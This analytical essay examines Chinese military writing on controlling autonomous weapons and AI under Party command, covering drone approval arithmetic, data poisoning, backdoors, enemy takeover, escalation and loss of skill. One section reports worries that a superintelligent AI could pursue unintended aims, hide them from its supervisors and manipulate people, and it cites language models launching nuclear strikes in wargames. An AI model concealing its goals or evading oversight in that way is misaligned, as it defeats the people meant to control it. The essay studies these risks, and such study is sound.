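Metcalf (2022), writing from outside China, states the problem most directly. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, he examines the few public PLA writings on the subject that carry some authority. He concludes that the army's overriding challenge is "squaring the circle", because it wants the benefits of autonomous AI while the Party demands absolute control. The PLA counts this as an ethical problem because it treats military ethics as a political subject, and officers are supposed to behave well by following the Party's guidance.

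Metcalf argues that the operator of an autonomous weapon must at some point "relinquish" control to the AI, which he calls unacceptable in current PLA doctrine. He cites no regulation for this, and he acknowledges that the PLA has no publicly available policy on military AI ethics. He seems to infer it from the principle of absolute leadership, reasoning that if the Party must control the army at all times, nobody may give up control of a weapon. Applied that strictly, the principle would also rule out sea mines and missiles that home in on a target by themselves. The PLA has both, so its doctrine must allow operators to give up some control. The unsettled questions are how long a weapon may act alone, over how large an area, and against which targets.

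Metcalf also noticed that none of his sources on AI ethics discussed the Party. He suggests that its role may simply go without saying. He also observes that recommending policy is the Party's prerogative, which may help explain the silence. A PLA researcher who worries about accountability for autonomous weapons will therefore often summarise Western scholars who worry about it. In 2021, two scientists at the National University of Defense Technology published an article on the ethics of such weapons that cited no Chinese publications. *自主武器如何变革未来战争*, by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun of the same university (2019), reviews a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre and presents its central question as whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines.

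Because PLA authors tend to write indirectly, their silence is weak evidence of whether they see a political problem. The squared circle is Metcalf's own diagnosis. He finds his sources' insistence on keeping AI under control consistent with a wish for Party control, but officers in any army might write the same thing. His argument is strongest as a deduction from the Party's principles, which are public and make no exception for machines.

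### The debate between Liang and Hong

On 30 March 2021, *PLA Daily* printed a debate on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. In Metcalf's summary, a contributor named Liang described intelligent weapons as the next step in humanity's long effort to improve its military power. Liang predicted that unmanned systems would eventually conduct nearly all combat and that wars would kill very few people.

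The other contributor, Hong, replied that humans would remain essential, from designing the systems to deciding to start a war and commanding operations. He said smarter weapons would require more high-level commanders, and that although the battlefield confrontation might be unmanned, "combat control must be manned". He also argued that fighting from a distance makes it easier to start wars and weakens moral restraint, citing the civilians killed by American drones in what he called Southwest Asia. To address this, he said, humans must keep the "right to fire".

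Metcalf takes the clash as a sign that the PLA, and by extension the Party, has not made up its mind. The column ended with a call for readers to work on the many questions that remained open, which would be an odd way to present a decision the Party had already made. The disagreement alone is weaker evidence, since an editor might print two sides of a settled matter to fill a debate column. The two writers also disagree less than it first seems. An army of drones whose operators approved every shot would fit both Liang's prediction about who will do the fighting and Hong's view of who should control it.

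Hong based his ethical case on the law of war and wrote about "humans" in general. Jia Yushu, a civilian academic at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already objected to such generality in *现代化战争中的人和装备* (2020), an essay on people and equipment in modern war. Jia complained that Chinese writers treat the maxim that people are the decisive factor as sacred dogma, and asked which people it refers to. The Party would have to choose between the designer, the operator, the commander and the commissar, because Hong's rule doesn't specify which humans it means.

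### The Party's controls applied to a machine

The Party's methods of controlling officers all have some technical counterpart, though the resemblance is often slight.

| Method | Effect on an officer | Nearest counterpart for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The Party examines his record before promoting him | Tests before the army accepts the weapon |
| Education | Political officers shape his beliefs | Training data and built-in rules |
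| Shared command | A commissar or committee must agree | A second authorisation |
| Surveillance | Commissars, inspectors and comrades report on him | Logs, video and position data |
| Punishment | He fears demotion or prison | Repair, retraining or scrapping |

**Vetting.** Wortzel (2024), a retired US Army colonel and former military attaché in Beijing, writes in *The PLA and Mission Command* that commissars keep files on everyone in a unit, including dossiers on security and political reliability. A drone has no past to put in a dossier. Engineers can test whether it hits the right targets, and if a thousand drones run the same software, testing one reveals a good deal about the others, which isn't true of a thousand lieutenants. But a mutinous officer's drones would pass the same test. A drone's loyalty depends on whose commands it accepts. The people who write the software and keep the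 codes control that, so the Party would need to vet them.

Political education works on beliefs and moods. In November 2026 *PLA Daily* described an air force exercise in which a battalion's political director, Peng, went from vehicle to vehicle before an attack. He reprimanded a confident veteran whose camouflage net had come loose, and calmed a nervous younger man with a pat on the shoulder. Asked why he treated them differently, Peng replied that mobilising troops is essentially work on people (做人的工作). A drone does not need calming, and its built-in rules affect its behaviour more dependably than a lecture affects an inattentive conscript. But those rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, whereas the Party hopes that a convinced soldier will know what it wants even when nobody has told him.

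Shared command is the easiest method to copy, because a weapon could require codes from both the commander and the commissar. But it fits badly with the PLA's structure. T2COM's table of political posts lists none below the company, so a single drone or a platoon's worth of them would operate below the lowest political officer. AI also affects shared command at higher levels. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports that PLA writers expect human-machine collaborative decision-making to become the norm. AI advice could then carry great weight with a Party committee, even though the AI is not a member and is not required to explain its advice.

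**Surveillance.** A machine has a clear advantage here because it can record where it went, what it detected and when it fired, whereas a soldier may lie to protect a friend. Someone still has to read the record, and a record of an attack comes too late to prevent it. In a unit of soldiers, comrades may hear about a plot while it is still only talk. Drones don't hear such talk, and they can't be put through the practices Wortzel describes, such as study groups that isolate people who resist the Party's view and sessions in which participants confess their mistakes.

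Fear of prison restrains an officer before he acts, but the prospect of being retrained or scrapped after a mistake doesn't restrain a drone. Although the Party can still punish people, Wu and Qiao, two *PLA Daily* contributors whom Metcalf quotes, warned in 2020 that responsibility for a malfunctioning weapon would spread among its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. Sharing the blame leaves each of them with less to fear. A regime less concerned with fairness could punish all of them, or just the officer who launched the weapon, but harshly punishing officers for faults they could not have detected would mainly discourage them from launching such weapons.

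In most of these cases the Party can shift its controls from the weapon to the people around it, but it loses the protection that comes from soldiers being able to refuse orders. An officer who wants to lead a company against the capital has to persuade or deceive about a hundred people, any of whom may disobey or inform on him. With drones he might need only a few operators and the right codes. The Party would find it easier to watch a few operators closely, but each one's loyalty would matter far more.

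### Political work in drone units

Published Chinese accounts of how political officers work in drone or AI-equipped units are hard to find. The PLA may well have internal guidance, since it usually sets up Party organisations wherever its forces go. Naval escort groups off Somalia, for instance, have temporary Party committees on board.

The army does use robots in loyalty education, as exhibits to interest cadets. 科技日报 (2024), China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that new cadets from the army's chemical defence academy visited the military museum, where they gathered around unmanned combat vehicles and robot dogs built to find and strike targets. The academy was applying the lessons of a Central Military Commission conference on political work and wanted to instil loyalty in the cadets from the start of their service.

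Peng's exercise gives a better idea of what would have to change. Umpires declared the battalion commander wounded, cut communications for ten minutes and removed several company commanders and political instructors. Peng took command and set up a new command post near the front, although a colleague advised him to withdraw. When the radios worked again, he announced that he was in charge and that the plan had not changed. Then he re-formed the temporary Party branches and moved Party members from the reserve into depleted platoons and vehicle crews.

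The story is a flattering portrait of a model officer and doesn't mention drones, but it shows how the Party expects to keep control when the chain of command breaks. During the ten minutes of silence, Party members among the troops could still keep others in line, and Peng could rebuild the organisation from whoever was left. A drone that loses contact has no one on board who could form a Party branch and decide what to do next. It can only follow its instructions, which may be to carry on, circle or fly home.

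*PLA Daily* argued in June 2026 that building unmanned forces requires changing the army's organisation and thinking as well as its technology and operational theory. A company of a dozen operators and 200 drones could keep its political instructor and its Party branch, and the instructor would have fewer people to look after. His hardest task would be understanding the software well enough to notice an operator misusing it.

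### Four hundred requests a minute

Hong wanted humans to keep the right to fire, which could require many officers. In a hypothetical attack on an enemy base, 200 drones each send two strike requests a minute, for a total of 400. An officer who needs 20 seconds to look at the image, check the location and decide can handle three requests a minute, so the unit needs about 134 officers. In general, the unit needs *N* × *r* × *t* / 60 officers, rounded up, where *N* is the number of drones, *r* is the number of requests per drone per minute and *t* is the number of seconds per check.

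After ten minutes, a single officer would have answered 30 requests and left 3,970 waiting, which would take him another 22 hours to answer.

If political control requires a commissar to sign each request as well, and he also takes 20 seconds, the staff needed doubles to 268 people. The delay also doubles, from 20 seconds to 40, if he waits for the commander's decision before he starts. The two could check requests at the same time, but then somebody would have to settle their disagreements.

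| What the officers approve | Commanders needed | Commanders and commissars |
|---|---|---|
| Each strike, 20 seconds per check | 134 | 268 |
| Each strike, 2 seconds per check | 14 | 28 |
| Groups of 20 strikes, 20 seconds per group | 7 | 14 |
| The whole mission, before launch | 1 | 2 |

A unit can use fewer people only if they spend less time on each decision or approve more with each one. An officer who approves 20 strikes in 20 seconds has one second for each, and even two seconds is hardly enough to judge a target. Approving the whole mission at once gives the officer time to think carefully, but the software then chooses every target.

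The result depends heavily on the assumed pace. If each drone sent one request every ten minutes, seven officers could handle all 200 at 20 seconds per check. Individual approval is realistic in a slow campaign but impractical in a dense attack, where the drones would be most useful. Real requests would also arrive in bursts, which would require more officers than a calculation based on averages. Even a single request can cause trouble. In the review after his exercise, Peng admitted that he had hesitated over one request for fire and nearly missed the opportunity.

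Other armies have the same problem. John Murray, a US Army general quoted in Asia Times' *Artificial intelligence and war without humans*, asked whether a person facing a swarm of a hundred drones could make a hundred separate decisions. The PLA differs in that two leaders share command. In a later paper, reported by The Washington Times (2025), Wortzel argued that this dual command will cause growing problems as AI systems require "rapid, decentralized responses". He told the newspaper, more cautiously, that it "may hinder" rapid decisions with AI.

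The PLA's emergency rule, which lets a commander act alone, offers a way around this. But every strike in a swarm attack might count as an emergency, which would leave the commissar with no part in the fighting. The committee, the commander and the commissar seem more likely to approve the area, the types of target and the time limit before launch. This would preserve shared command on paper and probably suit most officers. Hong's right to fire would then apply to the launch rather than to each strike.

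### Does AI strengthen the centre?

One argument that AI will tighten the Party's control starts from an older argument about how much freedom commanders should give their subordinates.

Western armies have long favoured *mission command*, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice. A commander tells his subordinates what to achieve, by when and with what resources, and they choose the method. This lets an army act faster because officers near the fighting don't have to wait for instructions, but the commander has to trust them.

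Some PLA officers like the idea of letting subordinates decide how to complete a task. Wortzel cites a 2021 *PLA Daily* article that recommended it. In 2022, four officers examined the American version in *China Military Science*, the journal of the academy that advises the Central Military Commission on doctrine. They traced it through US Army manuals from 1905 on and implied that the PLA should study and perhaps adopt it. According to Wortzel, they quoted Engels, Mao and Xi to protect themselves against criticism. They had reason to be careful, because officers who choose their own methods have less need of a Party committee.

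Practice has moved more slowly. In a 2018 exercise, trainee non-commissioned officers ran an entire missile firing unit themselves, whereas earlier trainees had only carried out an instructor's orders at their own positions. The newspaper called this a "baby step". Wortzel stresses that publication of the 2022 article doesn't mean the PLA has accepted the doctrine.

Wortzel believes Xi encourages innovation in science and weapons, but much less in how officers command. He expects officers and soldiers to follow central orders more closely and to "depend on automated decisionmaking", so that they don't need the freedom to interpret a commander's intent. If he is right, AI would appeal to Xi as a way to get the speed of mission command without having to trust officers' judgment. Mayer (2025) reaches a similar view in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*. He argues that a 2020 strategy textbook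 by China's National Defense University presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, and that senior leaders could use AI to monitor operations in detail. He quotes no passage from the textbook that shows this, so his argument is better treated as a plausible hypothesis than as a finding about Chinese doctrine.

Technology has let senior commanders take over decisions from their subordinates before. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes an American four-star general who watched a drone's video feed of a compound for two hours, concluded that it was a legitimate target and personally ordered the strike. With good enough communications, a chairman in Beijing could do the same, and a brigade commander could not easily mislead him about what was on the screen.

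But the general needed two hours for one compound. In two hours the 200 drones in the example would send 48,000 requests. Live video lets a leader take over any one decision, but he can't take over all of them. AI could sort the requests and show him the important ones, but he would then depend on how the software ranks them. *PLA Daily's* warning that AI conceals uncertainty throughout the chain of command applies especially to the man at the top, who is furthest from the events. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes a more ambitious system, an AI "command brain" that helps direct whole battles, as still a distant prospect and links it to political risk.

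Beijing could also centralise control by writing the rules in advance. It could decide what every drone may attack, where and for how long, and the drones would apply those rules without reinterpreting them locally, as Chinese leaders have long feared generals would. This is the best argument that autonomy serves the Party. It also shows that a weapon can act largely independently of its operator while the capital tightly limits what it does.

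Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars in Beijing, argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020) that AI encourages decentralised networks at the tactical and campaign levels, because such networks are more effective and flexible and survive attack better. A network that passes information in a decentralised way can still run on rules from a single office. This distinction helps to reconcile Wortzel's two positions, that AI suits Xi's taste for central orders and that it demands decentralised responses, because Beijing can write the rules even though the responses have to happen at the front.

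Rules written in advance stop working when something unexpected happens. A commander in the field could then ask Beijing for new instructions if the communications link still worked. An enemy would try to jam that link early in the war, so the Party would have to decide beforehand what its drones should do if they lose contact. If the drones stop, the enemy can disarm them by jamming the radio. If they continue, they will keep killing, and neither the Party nor anyone else will be able to call them back.

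## The failures Chinese military writers fear

Chinese military writers worry that a drone could keep killing after it loses contact, even if it is following its instructions exactly. They also worry about machines that deviate from their instructions, act on false information or come under enemy control. They usually treat these as problems to solve while building an army full of AI, and seldom as reasons to do without AI.

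### Unpredictable behaviour

In August 2026, *PLA Daily* contributors Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao warned that "military agents" (军事智能体) could lead to loss of control, blurred moral responsibility and dependence on technology. They use the term for systems that combine hardware, algorithms and rules of interaction, and that can identify targets, judge a situation and plan their actions by themselves. They link loss of control to autonomy because a more autonomous agent is harder to predict and more likely to stray from its set goal. A single misjudgment in a complicated battle, they write, could do irreparable damage or start a catastrophic chain reaction.

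This could happen because, as the writers describe them, agents keep learning in combat and work in networks. Suppose a radar-hunting drone reliably recognises enemy radars in tests. In the first week of a war the enemy puts out decoys, so the drone learns to rely less on the antenna's shape and more on the heat of the generator beside it. Field hospitals also have generators, so if the drone shares what it learned with the network, hundreds of drones may start attacking hospitals. Nobody would have ordered the change, and no test before the war could have revealed it.

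China's working paper to the UN lists learning "beyond human expectations" among the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Kong and colleagues, writing in the army's newspaper, count learning as a defining feature of an agent and say that its capabilities keep expanding as it learns. They are recommending a trait that Chinese diplomats list as a danger sign. The two positions don't formally conflict, because an agent that accepts a recall signal falls outside the proposed ban.

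Earlier writers worried more about machines that could not adapt. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed Chinese articles. Some writers complained that AI could solve problems only within a specific range and responded badly to new situations. One writer called total autonomy for machines "a disaster for the whole human race". A minority expected machines to replace people anyway, because war would become too fast and complex for people.

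### Reasoning that nobody can check

A commander who doubts a staff officer's plan can ask for the reasons. He can't do this reliably with a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, because it computes its answers using millions or billions of numerical settings that don't correspond to reasons a person would recognise. He may therefore accept a bad recommendation without seeing anything wrong with it.

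The problem grows as armies link systems together, because the hidden uncertainty that *PLA Daily* described in November 2026 can build up along the chain of command. Suppose a report passes through five programs, which detect a vehicle, identify it, merge the sighting with others, predict where the vehicle is going and rank it as a target. If each program is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten programs, the figure falls to about 60%. The commander sees a single map that doesn't show which step was doubtful.

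*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) calls this kind of confusion "artificial intelligence fog", after the fog of war. The essay, which *PLA Daily* printed in January 2025, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong and Hu both teach at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They accept that AGI would make fewer mistakes than people, but they fear that it could be more dangerous for that reason, because commanders would stop checking it, become overconfident and be tempted into desperate gambles.

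An AI system's mistakes may also be hard to notice. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, reports that Chinese scholars worry about errors unlike any a human would make, which users may overlook because they cannot imagine them. Other writers worry about hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact, and about "information cocoons", in which an algorithm shows a commander only what fits the patterns it has found, so he misses other intelligence or options.

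In a *PLA Daily* essay of 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng praise such filtering, in which algorithms strip out clutter and give the commander cleaned and ranked intelligence instead of raw data. The same process produces an information cocoon. Two contributors to the newspaper were more sceptical in June. They argued that a flood of information can create new kinds of fog, and that a mechanical faith in precise command risks misjudgment and rigid tactics. They advised commanders to practise deciding on incomplete information, since complete information will never arrive.

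### Bad data and captured machines

AI learns from examples, and the PLA has few from real combat, having fought no major war since 1979. Wang and colleagues found that researchers complain of scarce data on complex air combat and underwater environments, where sensors work poorly. A system trained mostly on exercises learns how PLA units behave when they play the enemy. Researchers propose adding simulated data, but a simulation contains any mistakes its designers made about the enemy.

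An enemy who gains access to the training data can poison it, for example by labelling pictures of his missile launchers as lorries so that the finished system ignores them. Without that access, he can still deceive the finished system with false inputs. Writers in the RAND survey expect fake signals, maps and videos designed to mislead the PLA's AI. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, an earlier writer thought the defects of deep learning left such systems "extremely vulnerable to attacks". Several writers in their survey predicted that armies would more often falsify or withhold an adversary's data and tamper with his programs. Officers who falsify reports could also corrupt the data from inside, but neither survey lists that among its writers' fears.

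An enemy may also take control of the weapon itself. One Chinese writer in the CNA survey cited an attack by 13 drones on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to gain control of six. To take over a drone, an enemy must find a weakness in its radio link or software and send commands that it accepts as genuine. A *backdoor*, a hidden way into a program left by someone who wrote or supplied it, may make this easier. The RAND survey found warnings about backdoors, malicious code, and attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on. Researchers at an army institute have devised a way to assess how vulnerable different PLA systems are.

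The attackers in these warnings are foreign. A good lock would also stop a mutinous Chinese officer who had stolen the codes, but not one the army had given them to.

### Escalation

Pressure to act quickly can start a war that nobody wanted. The *PLA Daily* contributor who charted the shrinking decision cycle in 2021 concluded that war was entering an age of instant kills, in which chances to gain an advantage disappear almost immediately. A commander who believes this has a strong reason to shoot first and knows that his enemy does too. Each side is then tempted to let machines respond without waiting for a person.

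Rong and Hu write that if AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence, which creates new security dilemmas and raises the risk of war. They also ask who should have the authority to fire. Leaving it with humans weakens deterrence, while giving it to machines makes life and death depend on something with no stake in either. As a warning, they cite wargaming research at Cornell University in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture.

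The danger remains even if the software is very accurate, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks before they happen and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. If the chance of an attack on any one day of a crisis is one in a thousand, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

A state that struck first at every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. A person with a few hours could look for other evidence, but there is no time for that if the response has to come within seconds. In their November essay, Zhang Guangshan and Meng recommend that commanders stop looking for the best plan and use current probabilities to choose one that is good enough. This advice is sensible for choosing a route but more dangerous for deciding whether to open fire.

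Some writers fear that AI will make war easier to start. Zhang (2024), in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in the Chinese navy's newspaper, expects AI to lower the threshold of war and widen the range of those who fight it. Three authors quoted in the RAND survey, one of them a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, warn that autonomous weapons would make "an individual hegemonic country", evidently the United States, more willing to intervene abroad. Others see the same technology as an opportunity. One writer in the CNA survey called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of warfare. An army that believes both that AI makes its enemies readier to fight and that striking first wins wars has more reason to act early in a crisis.

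### Loss of human skill

Kong and colleagues fear a dependence that develops during years when the machines work well. Officers let software plan marches and choose targets, so they practise less and become worse at both. If an enemy then destroys the system or it breaks down, the army's fighting power drops "off a cliff" (断崖式下降). When umpires cut communications for ten minutes in the air force exercise, the political director Peng could take command because he knew how to run a battalion without communications. An officer who has only ever chosen between three plans on a screen might be unable to write one without the software.

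The three contributors add that an army that commits too heavily to one kind of technology may become locked into it and stop developing new ideas about war. This would be hard to detect in peacetime because exercises would probably rely on the same technology.

The RAND survey found a related complaint that officers don't understand AI well enough to use it. The two problems call for different training. An officer who doesn't understand AI may distrust sound advice or ask the wrong question. One whose skills have decayed may operate the software perfectly but still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

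### Machines with aims of their own

The failures described so far could happen with a machine that has no purposes beyond its task. Rong and Hu also consider a machine more intelligent than the people in charge of it. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They also report that some research teams doubt humans can supervise superintelligent AI. Such a system might pursue an aim its makers never intended, and it could hide this from its supervisors if it understood them better than they understood it.

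The essay repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that computers need not send out killer robots, because they could get humans to pull the trigger. Rong and Hu expect AGI to form close relationships with people through language and to change how they see the world. They warn that people with malicious intent could use this influence to control the will to fight, and they wonder whether humans might come to worship AGI as a new "deity".

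They pose much of this as questions and don't claim that such a machine is near. They conclude that AI must be "aligned" with human values and remain under human control. The English translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The August 2026 article on agents does warn of loss of control, but it attributes this to an agent misjudging a situation or malfunctioning, and doesn't suggest that an agent might have goals of its own.

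### How the fears changed

Several surveys allow a rough comparison over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the one by Bresnick.

| Sample | Articles | Period | Main kinds of source | Prominent worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 | October 2017 to December 2020 | Newspapers, 69% of articles from *PLA Daily* | Attack, corrupted data, inflexibility, first strikes, ethics |
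| CSET | 59 | 2020 to 2022 | Journal articles by officers, engineers and academics | Untrustworthy AI, cyber security, weak testing, escalation, friendly fire |
| *PLA Daily* articles on military theory | About 370 | 2023 | One newspaper | Biased data, malfunction, loss of human control, escalation, manipulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 100 | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 mostly technical journals, plus news and commentary | Scarce data, untrained users, backdoors, information cocoons, hallucinations |

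From top to bottom, the table seems to show concerns shifting from large questions about war and ethics to the practical difficulties of making AI work. That would make sense for an army that had begun to buy and use the technology, but the CSET survey already contains both kinds of concern. The Chinese writers it covers complained about poor sensors, data management and standards, but many also had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war at all, because it might kill civilians, hit their own side or escalate a conflict. CSET notes that these misgivings contradict some American accounts of Chinese attitudes.

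The apparent change comes at least partly from the choice of sources. Newspaper essayists write about the nature of war, while the RAND survey includes journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose contributors write about missiles. Wang and colleagues found little on escalation or on AI acting beyond human control. But both worries appeared in *PLA Daily* in 2023, and Rong and Hu discussed them at length in an essay published in January 2025, within the RAND survey's period. One prominent essay doesn't contradict the survey's finding, but it shows that the subject was not forbidden. The survey also relied partly on abstracts, because many journals don't offer full texts online, and an abstract may omit a worry raised late in the paper.

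Chinese military writers' basic worries appear to have been stable since at least 2017, while their technical worries have become more specific. They now complain about hallucinations as well as corrupted data. Few people had reason to discuss hallucinations before language models came into wide use.

### Fears of any army and fears of a party army

Most of these fears would be familiar in Washington, because any army suffers if its drones hit hospitals, its officers lose their skills or an enemy takes over its weapons. CSET found that several of the obstacles Chinese experts describe, including cyber security and trustworthy AI, resemble those facing the US military. In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) expects AI to leave commanders with less work assembling information and more work judging uncertainty, a view similar to one in *PLA Daily*.

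Some of the same failures, such as opacity, do extra harm to a regime that fears disloyalty. Suppose a drone destroys a friendly headquarters during a political crisis. Engineers in any army would look for the fault, but the Party's inspectors would also have to find out whether the operator had arranged the attack. If nobody can explain why the software chose that target, they may be unable to tell a malfunction from treason. That could let a disloyal officer blame the algorithm and might leave an innocent one unable to clear himself. This weakens the fear of punishment, which the Party relies on for much of its control.

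Decentralised networks raise a similar problem. In their November essay, Zhang Guangshan and Meng welcome networks of soldiers, drones and sensors that observe and judge for themselves and can keep working after the enemy destroys a command post. The navy's Zhang Long expects weapon systems with a weak centre, or none, to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". For most armies, decentralisation is chiefly a matter of survival in battle. But in the PLA, the Party committee and the commissar work at the headquarters, so a network that can fight without its headquarters can also fight without them. Neither essay treats this as a political risk.

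### A political danger?

None of these writers clearly describes a misbehaving machine as a danger to the Party's rule. The August 2026 article on agents is the best test because its section on risks covers topics from moral responsibility to the decay of skills, yet the article never mentions the Party. Kong and colleagues write that humans must keep their leading place, and they describe the harms as military and ethical.

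Rong and Hu fear that AGI could overturn "the entire civilization system constructed by humanity". That would presumably include the Party, but they are concerned with humanity as a whole. Zhang insists that war must serve politics however far AI develops. A machine that started a war by itself would break that rule, though Zhang does not say so.

The third text, from 2019, is an article on strengthening political work in an age of military AI. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, its author, Lu Shaode, expected AI and brain science to produce ways of attacking and controlling the thoughts of enemy soldiers and the public, and expected this to become the key to victory. Lu cited unnamed media reports that the United States had used a brain-control weapon in Iraq and that Russia had built a "zombie gun". These claims deserve no credence. Lu was writing about weapons used on people's minds,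 not about machines that behave in unintended ways. Pollpeter and Kerrigan themselves suggest that if machines do the fighting, political indoctrination and the will to sacrifice will matter less, and the PLA has long regarded both as advantages over its enemies.

Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of concern in their sources. They found little about political instability caused by AI and no article specifically about making military AI "politically reliable". They suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted in any system it adopts. They also say that sensitive risks may be discussed only in classified or internal journals.

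Secrecy and caution probably explain some of the silence, since a colonel gains nothing by writing about how the Party might lose its army. But military newspapers do discuss threats to Party control when the threat comes from people, as their attacks on "nationalizing" the army show. Contributors may also call an AI failure catastrophic. So many of them likely think of a machine as equipment, which can break or fall into enemy hands but cannot be disloyal. Civilian regulators have taken a broader view of what AI can do to the Party. While the RAND survey was finding no articles on politically reliable military AI, other government departments were issuing rules on AI-generated content, and some of those rules penalise output that defames the PLA.

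## How Chinese engineers and military writers propose to keep AI under control

Chinese military writers who warn about AI usually recommend remedies as well. In an August 2026 PLA Daily article that described the dangers of military agents, Kong and colleagues wrote that the army can't ignore those dangers, but that it would be even worse to stop eating for fear of choking (因噎废食). In November, PLA Daily published further proposals by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, who paired each risk with countermeasures. Together, the two articles cover stages from the design of a weapon's chips to assigning blame for its mistakes. There is much less evidence about what the army has done with this advice.

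### Home-grown chips and software

Kong and colleagues want China to master its own algorithm frameworks, chip designs and basic software, and to have substitutes in key areas, presumably in case a foreign supplier cuts China off. They use the standard official phrase 自主可控, roughly "self-reliant and controllable". Because 自主 also describes a drone's autonomy, they use the same word for something they consider dangerous in a weapon and protective in the industry that makes it.

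A foreign supplier could hide a backdoor in a chip or stop providing updates during a crisis. A Chinese engineer could also hide a backdoor, but the Party can vet him beforehand and arrest him afterwards. Besides protecting against sanctions, self-reliance therefore serves a political purpose by letting the Party apply its usual controls to the people who make the technology.

Using Chinese chips does not prevent accidental errors, since they run a faulty program just as foreign chips would. It also leaves the data exposed. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, 張's article for a Taiwanese navy journal, recommends that Taiwan contaminate the data that PLA systems rely on and mislead those systems with tactical decoys. The Taiwanese navy could do both without access to the PLA's chips.

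PLA writers have turned to DeepSeek, which suggests that the army has made the most progress with home-grown models. Computing power is a bigger problem. The English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* cites Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models and acknowledged in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. If the army insisted on using only Chinese chips, it would probably have to accept weaker systems, at least for a while.

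### Rules before algorithms

Designers can also limit what a weapon is able to do. The 2023 PLA Daily article on mixed formations describes uncrewed vehicles that operate with a set starting state and end state, and under constraints in between. For the radar-hunting drone, the constraints might be a map of the permitted area, a list of targets and a time limit. Kong and colleagues go further and ask for "multiple safety valves" in the algorithms, the system architecture and the hardware. A hardware valve might be a separate circuit that disarms the warhead whenever the drone is outside the permitted area, regardless of the targeting software's output.

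On 1 October 2026 PLA Daily published an article titled 军规先于算法 ("military rules before algorithms"). Despite its title, it opens with fighting power rather than safety. The article argues that AI has become strategic high ground in the rivalry between great powers, but that a technical lead does not turn into combat ability by itself. It says muskets, tanks and even nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command, never through the technology alone. If that is right, an army that buys advanced software but keeps its old rules will gain little from it. Rules about who may launch a drone, and against what, would then both restrain the machine and give a cautious officer enough confidence to use it.

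Sheng and colleagues explain how such rules could replace much of the command structure. In a traditional army, reports go up through layers of headquarters and orders come back down, a process they consider too slow for intelligentized warfare. They want the main work of command to happen earlier, when people design the rules. Headquarters would set common rules of engagement, the limits of each unit's authority and the logic for cooperation between units. Huge numbers of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would then sense, judge and act by themselves within those rules, producing what Sheng and colleagues call "order within disorder".

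Built-in limits are very useful in battle because they work instantly and without a radio link. They fail when something happens that the designers did not foresee, or when the machine has wrong information about its own situation. For example, an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals could make a drone's navigation system show that it was still inside its permitted area after it had left.

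Limits of this kind could even help against the mutinous officer. If the drones' hardware prevented them from arming anywhere near Beijing, his attack on the capital would fail even though his codes were genuine. Neither article suggests this, and it would also prevent loyal forces from using those drones to defend the capital. The officer might also find an engineer willing to change the map. The PLA presumably builds ordinary limits into its missiles and drones already, but there is no public account of what those limits are for weapons that choose their own targets.

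### Testing

Sheng and colleagues want the army to check AI systems throughout their life cycles, set standards for stability and refuse to put any system into service until it has passed a stability test. Testing would catch a drone that regularly confuses buses with radar trucks, but it is less good at ruling out rare errors. If a drone makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That still allows an average of up to about 30 errors in 10,000 attacks, and the calculation assumes that the war resembles the test.

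In the same article, Sheng and colleagues also want the system to keep learning during the war, "like a living organism", because they expect the side whose forces evolve faster to win. This creates a bigger difficulty, since a system that learns in combat soon differs from the one that passed the test. They propose building simulation checks into the learning process, which would help if the army had time to run them before each change took effect.

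Testing weapons one at a time can also miss problems that arise when many operate together. A contributor to PLA Daily warned in 2020 that several AI systems on one battlefield could interfere with one another and make accidents more likely. The same writer described a prisoner's dilemma in which countries field AI they know to be unreliable because no great power dares to fall behind. Rong and Hu also thought it very likely that immature weapons would reach the battlefield. Both warnings suggest that an army under pressure would grant waivers to weapons that failed their tests.

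The PLA does some testing, including the army institute's work on vulnerability, but the Chinese experts in the CSET survey thought the PLA's testing was weak.

### Dividing the work

Kong and colleagues ask the army to decide in advance which steps people lead and which steps agents carry out alone, an arrangement they call "human in the loop, intelligent support". A fixed division would stop tired staff from gradually handing more tasks to the agents until nobody remembered who had approved the change.

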